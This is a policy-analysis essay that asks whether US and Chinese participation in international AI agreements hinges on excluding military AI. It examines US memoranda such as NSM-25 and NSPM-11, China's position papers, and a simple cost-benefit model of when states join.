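# Whether United States and Chinese Participation in AI Agreements Hinges on Military Carve-outs

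## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

An international AI agency is a proposed body that would set common rules for artificial intelligence and check that states follow them. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) cites calls for such an agency from the legal scholar Simon Chesterman in 2021 and the researchers Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel in April 2023. Two months later, the UN Secretary-General backed the idea. Governments have been less enthusiastic, and the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in late 2024, did not mention an agency.

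Anyone drafting a charter for an international AI agency has to decide whether it covers military AI. One argument for leaving it out is that the United States and China, which lead the field and whose armed forces want the technology, would stay away if the agency's rules and inspectors reached into their defence ministries. An agency without them would govern little of the most advanced AI. This argument rests on the price-of-participation claim, which is that the United States and China will join an AI agreement only if it has a military carve-out. A military carve-out is any feature of an agreement that keeps military or national-security AI outside its obligations.

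If the claim is true and the drafters ignore it, they get a thorough charter without the United States and China, its two most important potential members. Acting on the claim if it is false would mean giving up oversight of armed forces for signatures they could have had anyway. Some campaigners reject that trade outright. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, published an open letter asking the negotiators of a European AI treaty to refuse blanket exemptions for national security and defence.

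### Who argues for leaving military AI out

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes a detailed case for a civilian-only body. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than individual firms, against common safety standards. States would then bar imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. The proposal excludes military AI, and the paper gives three reasons for starting with civilian AI.

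One reason is that private firms lead. They cite figures for 2022 showing that the US government invested about $3 billion in AI and American firms about $47 billion. Another is that civilian regulation is feasible, because the leading AI states were already debating domestic rules that an international body could extend. The last is that arms control "is often unsuccessful and tends to be difficult and slow", so civilian regulation should not have to wait for it.

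None of these reasons is that Washington or Beijing would refuse to join. The third comes closest, but it is about delay, which states could address by pursuing civilian and military regulation in parallel, as Trager and colleagues recommend. They call military regulation urgent and describe an "IAEA for AI" covering both civilian and military uses as a desirable goal. They do worry about powerful states staying out, but they raise that concern when discussing voting rules. They say some states may need weighted votes or permanent board seats, because without that influence over decisions "these actors may not participate in the regime at all".

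The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence is sometimes treated as a second source for the claim, though a weaker one. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), its report, contains the sentence "The focus should be on civilian applications of AI", but this refers to a small coordinating office inside the UN Secretariat, and the experts don't connect it to participation. They did not recommend an agency. In consultations, they found little appetite among member states for an expensive new organisation, and they thought nobody had yet made the case for one with powers of verification and enforcement. Their list of what a future agency might do includes monitoring AI systems that could threaten international peace and security, which is hard to read as a civilian remit. They also urge governments to draw red lines against AI that selects and engages targets autonomously.

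Other papers supply the half of the claim about why the two countries matter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the United States and China as the actors "whose participation is key to any AI agreement" and makes them the founding members of its executive council. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the NATO states and China sign, and works out exit conditions from there. But the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has published advice that middle powers should press on with military AI talks and not worry about how far the two great powers take part.

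None of the texts examined states the strong form of the claim. They do contain two reasonable premises, that the United States and China matter and that states resist limits on their arms, from which a reader can easily infer it. The inference is plausible, but it is an empirical prediction about two particular governments, and neither premise tests it.

### What counts as a carve-out, and what counts as joining

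Carve-outs come in four forms. One is a scope exclusion, a clause in the text of the agreement itself. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, has such a clause. According to the Council of the EU's summary, the convention does not cover activities that protect national security interests. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) lists this as the first of three exemptions in the final text.

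An agreement is silent on military AI if its text neither includes nor excludes it. One example is the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China both endorsed at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023.

A national-security exception keeps military AI under the rules but lets a state withhold information or access when it invokes security. Trade law has long had a clause of this type in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a government withhold information if it judges that disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

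Finally, a separate track assigns military AI to one forum and civilian AI to another. The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits are one such forum for military AI.

The line these devices draw between civilian and military AI is blurry. Trager and colleagues say at one point that the distinction depends on how people use the technology, but their formal definition counts AI as civilian unless the state itself directs its development for sensitive work, such as that of armies and spy agencies. A commercial language model that an army licenses for planning would be military based on its use but civilian under the formal definition. The Advisory Body wrote that regulators can easily separate civilian from military uses in aviation and shipping, but not in general-purpose AI. A "civilian-only" agency might therefore supervise much of what armed forces use, which matters when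 interpreting a government's decision to accept or reject one.

"Joining" also needs careful definition, because there are at least six degrees of it. A government can attend a meeting, endorse a non-binding text, vote for a resolution, sign a treaty, ratify it, and comply with it. Governments often do some of these without the others. China sent a delegation, whose leader set out Beijing's position, to the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, but according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, both China and the United States stayed out of the resulting declaration. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that about a third of the countries present agreed to it. Analysts had already noticed this pattern in China's behavior when 45 countries joined a US-led military AI declaration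 without it. Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* cited their view that Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its military options.

News reports tend to blur these differences. Fortune (2024) wrote that China had not "signed" the document from the previous REAIM summit, in Seoul, which was not legally binding and set out no penalties. The headline of Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* called the 2025 declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit a treaty, which it was not. Even signing a treaty does not bring it into force. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, lists the United States among the first signatories of the Council of Europe convention in September 2024, but the convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into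 force.

### Necessary, sufficient, or both

Saying that participation "hinges on" a carve-out means both that the carve-out is necessary (the state will not join without it) and that it is sufficient (the state will join with it). Either claim can be true without the other, as a small model shows.

Suppose a state values the civilian part of a deal at C, the military part at M, and staying out at zero. M is what the state gains from its rival's restraint minus what it loses by restraining itself and exposing its secrets to inspectors. M can be negative, as it is under the price-of-participation claim. The state joins the full text, which covers both parts, if C + M > 0. It joins the carved-out text, which covers only the civilian part, if C > 0. The numbers below are illustrative and are not estimates for any real government.

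| C | M | Full text (C + M) | Carved-out text (C) | Effect of the carve-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −5 | −2: refuses | 3: joins | Pivotal |
| 3 | −1 | 2: joins | 3: joins | Unnecessary |
| −2 | −1 | −3: refuses | −2: refuses | Insufficient |
| −1 | 4 | 3: joins | −1: refuses | Drives the state away |

A carve-out is pivotal when a state joins with it and would refuse without it. In the model, this requires C to be positive and M to be negative enough to outweigh C. Read strictly, the price-of-participation claim is that both the United States and China are in the top row.

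The second row is most likely to mislead an observer. This state would sign the full text, but it gets 3 from the carved-out version and only 2 from the full one, so it has good reason to ask for the carve-out and to hint that it will walk away otherwise. A negative M is enough to make a government lobby for an exemption, but whether it would leave without one also depends on C, which its diplomats will not disclose voluntarily.

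In the third row, the objection is to the agreement's civilian terms, so a military exemption would not resolve it. The American refusal to sign the Paris declaration may belong here, because Vice President JD Vance objected that regulation could kill a transformative industry.

The bottom row is quite possible, though it sounds odd. A government might expect civilian rules to hurt its companies slightly but badly want limits on a rival's autonomous weapons. If the agreement excluded military AI, that government would have no reason to join.

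The model leaves out two things that affect M. The first is what each state expects of its rival, since the rival's restraint is worth something only if the rival also joins and complies. If the 4 in the bottom row is a gain of 7 minus a loss of 3, and the rival stays out, M falls to −3 and the state refuses the full text as well. The second is the form of the carve-out. Suppose the −5 in the top row is a gain of 2 minus a loss of 7, and a national-security exception lets the state shield enough secrets to reduce the loss to 4. M becomes −2, the total becomes 1, and the state joins an agreement that still covers its military. It needed a concession, but a much smaller one than full exemption.

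### The four-cell test

Nobody can observe C and M directly, but the public record shows whether an agreement covers military AI and whether a state joined or refused, which gives four possible combinations.

| | State joins | State refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Text covers military AI** | C + M > 0. No carve-out was necessary for this text. | C + M was not positive. This fits the claim, but the civilian part may be the reason. |
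| **Text leaves military AI out** | C > 0. The carve-out was enough here, or there was no need for one. | C was not positive. The carve-out was not sufficient. |

If the claim is right, the United States and China will join agreements that have a military carve-out (the top-right cell) and stay out of those that don't (bottom-left). Joining without a carve-out (top-left) counts against necessity, and staying out despite one (bottom-right) counts against sufficiency. The weight of a case depends on the degree of participation. Endorsing a vague declaration barely constrains a defence ministry, so a state that does so without a carve-out provides only weak evidence that it would join a binding agency with inspectors on the same terms.

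The top row is also harder to interpret because many texts that cover military AI, including the REAIM declarations, cover nothing else. A state joins these if M alone is positive. A state with C = 3 and M = −1 would refuse a purely military declaration but join an agency that covered both civilian and military AI. Refusing a military-only text therefore shows that a government dislikes the military part on its own, but not that it would give up a valuable civilian agreement to avoid it.

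The bottom-left cell is the easiest to over-read. A United States or Chinese signature on a civilian-only text doesn't show that the exemption secured the signature, because the states in the first two rows of the earlier table, (3, −5) and (3, −1), both sign that text. The signature shows that C is positive but gives no information about M, the number in dispute.

A carve-out might also reflect drafting habit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the domestic AI rules of its sample, with the EU's AI Act the clearest example. Drafters who exempt the military at home may well do the same in international agreements, whether or not any country has threatened to leave.

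The United States signed the Council of Europe convention, which exempts national security, but its signature does not prove that the exemption secured its participation. According to Hoxtell, whose account draws on interviews, American officials had argued for covering national-security uses. The European Commission had no mandate from EU member states to include them, and the Americans gave way. The officials had reasoned partly that coverage would keep out governments such as China's unless those governments accepted the obligations. This is close to the claim that China's participation depends on a carve-out, but the officials used it as an argument against one. Their position on national-security uses does not establish what they would have accepted for weapons.

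The Americans did set a condition about private companies. They would accept binding rules only on public uses of AI, with each state free to choose whether to apply the treaty to its private sector, and they said Washington could not sign otherwise. A state in the second row of the table might say the same thing as a bluff, but there was reason to believe the Americans because the Biden administration had little legal authority to regulate private AI and Congress had not granted it more.

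Evidence of that quality would also settle the question for military AI. A government would say it will join only if military uses are exempt, and it would have a visible reason to mean it. The evidence would be even better if a government changed its answer when negotiators added or removed the military clause and changed nothing else in the text.

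## How United States policy separates military AI from civilian AI

The last two American administrations each wrote one set of rules for AI in civilian agencies and another for the armed forces and spy agencies. This seems to support the claim that American participation in AI agreements depends on military carve-outs, because a government that exempts its military from its general AI rules at home might well demand the same exemption from an international agency.

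### Biden's order and memorandum

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his administration's main order on AI, in October 2023. It covered subjects from safety tests on large models to consumer protection, and gave White House staff 270 days to draft a separate memorandum on AI in military and intelligence work. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, then wrote rules for agencies' use of AI that excluded "national security systems".

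Federal law defines a national security system mainly by its function. The category includes systems that agencies use for intelligence, for commanding forces or as part of a weapon. It excludes routine administrative systems such as payroll, even if they belong to the Defense Department. Each of the two sets of rules therefore covers some of the department's systems.

Biden signed the separate memorandum, NSM-25, in October 2024. The memorandum set up governance frameworks and partnerships for responsible use and international collaboration, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. A companion framework prohibited some uses of AI outright. For example, it barred agencies from removing humans from the steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The framework also named "high-impact" uses,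 which agencies could pursue only with safeguards such as testing and risk assessment.

In NSM-25, which kept military AI separate at home, Biden also gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting international norms on AI governance, including guidance on dealing with competitors and working through the UN and the G7. About three weeks after the memorandum, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, an international counterpart to the US nuclear rule.

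### What NSPM-11 changed

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office in January 2025, but NSM-25 remained in force until 5 June 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which covers the companion framework and its nuclear rule. The published text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons.

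In its *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum, the White House explained the change by saying that NSM-25 had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the shift as one from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

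Adoption, one of NSPM-11's four policy pillars, requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and get the most advanced models to national-security staff without delay. Under a second pillar, adaptation, agencies take commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers and fit it to military and intelligence work, building their own systems where commercial ones are unsuitable. A third, accountability, makes commanders and agency heads answerable for using AI lawfully and forbids using it to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance.

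Assurance is the pillar that matters most for an international agency. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no "commercial entity or adversary" can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on.

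This clause came a few months after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February 2026. NSPM-11 lets the government punish similar conduct in future. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the four pillars. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

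Military and civilian AI fall under several sets of rules with different authors, but the rules are partly connected. NSPM-11 ordered the OMB director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security standards, to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems. The OMB director also writes the rules for civilian agencies, and the policy should "maximize consistency" with those rules "to the extent appropriate".

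| Use of AI | Rules | Who writes them |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian agencies' work | OMB memorandum M-25-21 | OMB |
| National security systems | Governance policy ordered by NSPM-11 | Committee on National Security Systems and the OMB director |
| Autonomy in weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon |
| Sensitive national-security issues | Classified annex to NSPM-11 | The memorandum names no author |

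The White House set a 90-day deadline for the policy, the annex and a revision of the weapons directive, making all three due by 3 September 2026. The annex may contain limits that outsiders cannot see, including a replacement for the nuclear rule, so the published text does not fully show what American forces are allowed to do.

NSPM-11 requires the intelligence agencies to give priority to studying foreign AI technologies, uses, and "AI governance and policies" that threaten the United States. Its only diplomatic task is for the Secretary of State to then write a strategy for sharing the agencies' findings with allies and partners and responding to those threats. NSM-25, which NSPM-11 replaced, had asked for a strategy to promote international norms, whereas NSPM-11 lists foreign AI governance among the possible dangers. NSPM-11 does not mention treaties, arms control or negotiations with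 rivals.

NSPM-11 instructs American agencies on buying, testing and using AI. A negotiating position would be out of place in it, so the lack of one does not imply a refusal to negotiate. Trump still reached an understanding on AI with Xi in Shenzhen later the same year.

### Human judgment over the use of force

The Pentagon issued its rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012, before either memorandum, and last revised them in January 2023. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action, although governments dispute the exact definition. The U.S. Department of Defense described the directive's aim as letting commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive also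 sets testing requirements and, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires that humans be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

The directive's key word, "appropriate", sets no minimum. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the 2012 version by the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a phrase that appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The 2023 revision kept that approach. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", and Breaking Defense quoted him saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

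Pentagon statements have since made this less clear. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published by the news outlet NOTUS, a defence official said in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the accounts from CSIS and Horowitz. The difference would matter in a treaty negotiation. A treaty that required a human to approve every strike would be stricter than existing American policy, while one that required "appropriate" human judgment would add little to what the Pentagon already claims to do.

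The order to revise the directive worried some members of Congress. The order's stated purpose is to have the armed forces adopt AI deliberately and without weakening commanders' authority, and it does not mention human judgment over the use of force. A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would offset the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. According to Senator Gallego's office (2026), he also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether the Pentagon had studied the chance that adversaries might cause or exploit accidents with autonomous weapons to make the United States lose its bases and overflight rights abroad. Horowitz, by then out of government, was less concerned. He told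 NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, but he also wanted Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

The revision was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions needed updating because people could not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. News coverage up to early December, three months after the deadline, contains no sign that the Pentagon had published a new version, though it may have issued one without announcing it. The 2023 text remains the best public evidence of American policy on human judgment.

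Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been pressing ahead with autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star headquarters. An internal memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent, calls for the command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

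Congress has mostly let the Pentagon regulate itself, although that may be changing. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the 2026 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets military policy, directed senior Pentagon officials to form a steering committee and write the department's own policy on the risks of advanced AI. For the 2027 act, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on autonomous weapons that stress human judgment and ultimate human responsibility. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the same provisions largely endorse lethal autonomous weapons and urge the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

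The committee's bill would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon and require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in AI-assisted attack planning, though it doesn't define that phrase. NOTUS reported in June that the bill had yet to reach the Senate floor. If passed, it would write into law something close to the nuclear rule that Trump rescinded along with NSM-25. It would also show that American lawmakers can accept legal limits on military AI when they write them themselves.

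The Pentagon does not always follow its own AI guidelines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the department's six tenets for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But Hegseth has openly prioritized speed, saying in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

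### From domestic rules to treaty conditions

These documents settle who regulates military AI inside the United States, but NSPM-11 does not state any treaty condition, meaning what Washington would do if other states offered it a particular text. Such conditions are more likely to appear in testimony to the Senate, whose consent the president needs to ratify a treaty, in negotiators' instructions, and in diplomats' explanations of their UN votes. The one American condition described so far, that the Council of Europe convention must not automatically bind private companies, emerged during the negotiations.

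The Biden administration's record is evidence against inferring that a government that exempts military AI from its domestic rules also wants it left out of international agreements. The administration kept national security systems out of its general AI rules at home, but in 2023 it launched a political declaration on military AI and sought other countries' support for it. Because the declaration was voluntary, it cannot show what Washington would have accepted in a treaty, but it does show that the administration did not want military AI kept out of every international text. Hoxtell reports that the Americans favoured covering national security during the Council of Europe talks. This would be further evidence if correct, though the account rests on interviews.

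Biden and Trump both kept separate rules for military AI, so those rules cannot explain why their diplomacy differed. Biden told his diplomats to promote international norms, while Trump told his to help allies respond to foreign threats.

The reasons for the separation better support the claim that participation hinges on a military carve-out. The Trump administration would not let an American company with a Pentagon contract decide which military uses of its own product were acceptable. It then ordered agencies to ensure that no vendor could switch off or alter a system that American forces rely on. A government that objects to this much interference from its own suppliers seems unlikely to admit foreign inspectors, some of whom might come from rival states. The White House fact sheet is worded more broadly than the memorandum and extends the bar to any entity, "commercial or otherwise",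 which would include an international agency.

This argument is stronger against some kinds of agency than others, because the clause is about control. An agency that could order a state to shut down a military AI system would hold the same power that NSPM-11 denies to vendors, while one that could only inspect and report would not. Inspections would still raise a secrecy problem, which also matters under NSPM-11 because it calls for tests that protect the confidentiality of AI systems. A national-security exception might solve part of that problem without exempting military AI altogether. The clause also allows interference that the government has approved, and ratifying a treaty would be one way to approve it.

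A vendor's limits also differ from a treaty's. When Anthropic restricts what the Pentagon can do, the United States gets no restraint from China in return. A treaty could offer that, and the administration has reason to value it, since NSPM-11 criticizes competitors for using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". In terms of the earlier model, the domestic record suggests that the United States would lose a lot by restraining its own military AI, especially now that it is building a command around autonomous weapons. The record shows much less about what the United States would gain from a rival's restraint, or how much it would value the civilian part of a deal. Nuclear arms control shows that the gain can outweigh the loss. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American civilian regulator, has no authority over nuclear weapons, yet under the New START treaty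 the United States let Russian inspectors visit its missile, submarine and bomber bases.

The vendor clause also suggests that excluding military AI from an agreement's scope might not be enough to bring Washington in. The American armed forces increasingly rely on commercial models. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, and NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran. If a civilian-only agency ordered one of those companies to withdraw or retrain a model it considered unsafe, the order would fall within the agency's civilian remit but could degrade a system that American forces were using in the field. If the administration meant what it wrote in NSPM-11, it would object to giving an agency that power, even in a charter that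 never mentioned the military.

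## What China says it wants for military AI

China wrote its most detailed public text on military AI for other governments, whereas NSPM-11 addresses American agencies. The Chinese text is therefore a better guide to what Beijing would ask for in a negotiation than to what the Chinese armed forces do.

China submitted that text, a position paper, in Geneva on 13 December 2021, at a conference reviewing the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is the forum for talks on autonomous weapons. China's state news agency, Xinhua (2021), reported that Li Song, the country's disarmament ambassador, called the paper China's first proposal to regulate military AI and the first of its kind under the convention.

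### The eight points of the 2021 paper

The English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), has eight points.

| Point | What China asks of states | Would it constrain a military? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic security | Develop and use military AI prudently; do not seek "absolute military advantage" | Hardly: no threshold |
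| Military policy | Never use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony | Hardly: it concerns motives |
| Law and ethics | Obey humanitarian law, reduce collateral harm, prevent indiscriminate effects | Mostly restates existing duties |
| Technological security | Keep weapons under human control and try to ensure that humans can suspend them at any time; restrict military use of AI data | Yes, if applied strictly |
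| Research and operations | Restrain research, keep humans responsible, train operators | Partly |
| Risk management | Regulate by tiers, avoid premature use, limit proliferation | Partly |
| Rule-making | Work towards a "universal international regime" | Not by itself |
| International cooperation | Help developing countries; remove barriers to technology | No: it constrains exporters |

The demand for human control would matter most to an army. A strict version of the rule would forbid a drone that can choose a target alone after an enemy jams its radio link, because nobody could suspend it. Jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. But China asks only that states make "efforts" to ensure that people can suspend weapons, and only for "relevant" weapon systems, which it doesn't define. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has a similar requirement, so the two governments' published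 positions on this point are fairly close.

Restricting the military use of AI data could also matter a great deal, since armies need data to train targeting systems, but the paper does not specify which data or uses. A ban on "premature" use would delay some weapons if someone other than their owner decided what was premature, but China proposes no outside judge. The restraint it proposes on research is explicitly *self*-restraint.

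China also left itself flexibility in the paper, which assumes that countries will keep developing advanced weapons and strengthening their "legitimate defense capabilities". It asks them to observe "national or regional ethical norms", which would let each government apply its own.

In its last point, unlike the others, China asks other states to give something up. It opposes "overstretching the notion of national security" and wants all countries to have access to technology for peaceful uses. It makes the same complaint about export controls. In 2024 China submitted a draft UN resolution on cooperation in peaceful uses, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs called such use and cooperation "inalienable rights of all states".

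### How the position developed

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, deals mainly with civilian AI. In its one sentence on armed forces, China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. In the closing paragraph, China supports discussions at the UN on establishing "an international institution to govern AI", with security among the subjects that the institution would coordinate. China does not ask for a military exemption, nor does it say that the institution should cover armed forces.

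China addressed military AI again in April 2025, when it responded to the UN General Assembly's invitation for submissions from member states. Its submission, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs titled *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), introduced the slogan "people-centered approach in military applications of AI". The slogan means that humans bear final responsibility, weapons stay under human control, and military AI respects human dignity and rights. The submission leaves open whether a human must decide when a weapon is launched, when a target is chosen, or at the strike itself.

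The State Council, China's cabinet, took up the subject that November in a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, compared it with the white papers of 1995 and 2005 and found that its chapter on "emerging fields", which covers outer space, cyberspace and AI, was new. The part on military AI repeats the call for human control and for a governance framework "based on broad consensus". It also says, in a single sentence, that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" and that it is building AI into its forces in line with global military trends and its own security needs.

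In the same chapter, China asks for a treaty on weapons in space. It calls a legally binding instrument "the fundamental solution" and cites a draft that it first submitted with Russia in 2008. Its request for AI regulation is weaker, with no draft and no call for a binding instrument. China may think it is too early for one, as it told the UN it wants governance that keeps up with the technology.

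Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, then presented "human-centered military artificial intelligence" at the REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026. The phrase was probably a different translation of the slogan in China's submission ten months earlier, which reads "以人为本的军事人工智能" in the Chinese version, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*. In Geopolitechs's translation of the ministry's readout, Li's five principles also match the submission's, in the same order: prudence, a people-centred approach, AI for good, agile governance and multilateralism. Li promised that China would "maintain policy transparency" while it kept bringing AI into its armed forces.

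China's later statements omit some of the strictest language from its 2021 paper. The 2025 submission, the white paper's pages on AI and the readout from A Coruña all keep the phrase "under human control", but none of them repeats the 2021 requests to make weapons suspendable at any time, to restrict the military use of AI data or to restrain research. The later texts are shorter, and two of them refer readers to the 2021 paper, so China has not withdrawn these requests. However, it has stopped pressing them, and they are the points that would restrict an army most.

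Officials have since kept to this general position. Defence Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin criticised "the unrestricted application of AI by the military" and "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" in remarks that China Daily (2026) published less than two weeks after the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits. Support from a defence official suggests that the position is more than diplomatic language. In a September speech to the Security Council, which the armed forces' news site carried, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said that humans must always have the power to make the final decision (中国军网's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026)).

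Chinese diplomats are less consistent about how large a role they want the UN to have. Fu called it the "main channel" for governing AI in general. The wording tends to be weaker for military AI alone. Li supported the UN's "due role", and Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) records Shen asking in June for an "appropriate" one. The difference may just be drafting habit.

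### Chinese law and the armed forces

Like the United States, China separates military from civilian rules at home. The Data Security Law of 2021 leaves rules on protecting military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The Cybersecurity Law has a similar clause for military networks.

The 2023 interim measures on generative AI have no military clause, but they also leave out internal military use because they apply only to services, such as chatbots and image generators, offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover an organisation that builds or uses a model without offering it to the public, such as an army running a planning tool for its own staff. If the army adapted a commercial chatbot, the measures would govern the public version but not the army's.

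The larger difference between the two countries is how much of their policy is public. Directive 3000.09 and NSPM-11, except for its annex, are public. No Chinese counterpart to the directive is publicly known. In its white paper, China acknowledges "the necessity to establish a quality control system and risk response mechanism" for military AI, but it does not describe either one or say whether they exist yet. A foreign government negotiating with Beijing would therefore know much less about the rules Chinese commanders already follow than about the American rules.

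Like the Biden administration, China has called for international rules on military AI even though it has separate rules for civilian and military AI at home. Its Foreign Ministry lists its plans for civilian AI alongside its 2025 submission on military AI, under *Artificial Intelligence Issues* on the Department of Arms Control's web pages.

### Whether China is asking for an exemption

In these texts, China asks states to regulate military AI, preferably through the UN, and does not make a military carve-out a condition of joining any agreement. This is weak evidence against the claim that China will join AI agreements only if they exempt military uses. If an exemption were a firm condition, the 2023 initiative would have been a natural place to state it, because China backed an international AI institution there.

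These papers are weak evidence about M in the earlier model, because asking for such rules commits a government to little. A government might publish all of them even if it would lose heavily from a treaty with inspectors, which would put M well below zero. Most of the requests concern aims, restate existing law or leave each state to judge its own conduct, and none of the papers provides for inspection.

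Vague wording can also have the same effect as a carve-out. Suppose an agency copied the Chinese texts into its charter and told its members to use military AI prudently, in line with their legitimate defence needs and their own ethical norms. The charter would cover military AI without any exclusion or national-security exception, but the members' armed forces would have to change almost nothing. China could join the agency without a carve-out, and its membership would be very little evidence of whether it would accept real limits.

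Access to technology is the closest thing in the papers to a condition for China's participation. The demand appears in the 2021 paper, the 2023 initiative and the white paper, and Fu repeated it to the Security Council on 24 November 2026, when he warned against "erecting technological barriers" (People's Daily's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)). In the model, access would raise C, the value to China of the civilian part of a deal. China might therefore join an agency that eased export controls even if its rules covered the military, and might stay out of one that left the controls in place even if it exempted the military.

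### How analysts read the position

Two weeks after China submitted the 2021 paper, a reviewer at the technology site The Next Web dismissed it as "gibberish" in an article headlined *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (The Next Web, 2021). The headline is right, since the paper bans no weapon. But "gibberish" goes too far, because the paper's request that humans be able to suspend a weapon has a definite meaning, and complying would mean giving up some military advantage. A commentary in Asia Times interpreted the paper as Beijing's attempt to present itself as a responsible power.

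A stronger objection is that the limits would bind the United States more than China. A country that is behind gives up little by promising not to seek "absolute military advantage". Chinese officials leave little doubt that they have the United States in mind. Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026) reports that Sun Xiaobo, who heads the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, made nearly the same charge against Washington in October. He was talking about nuclear forces and missile defence, but he used the same vocabulary as the AI papers.

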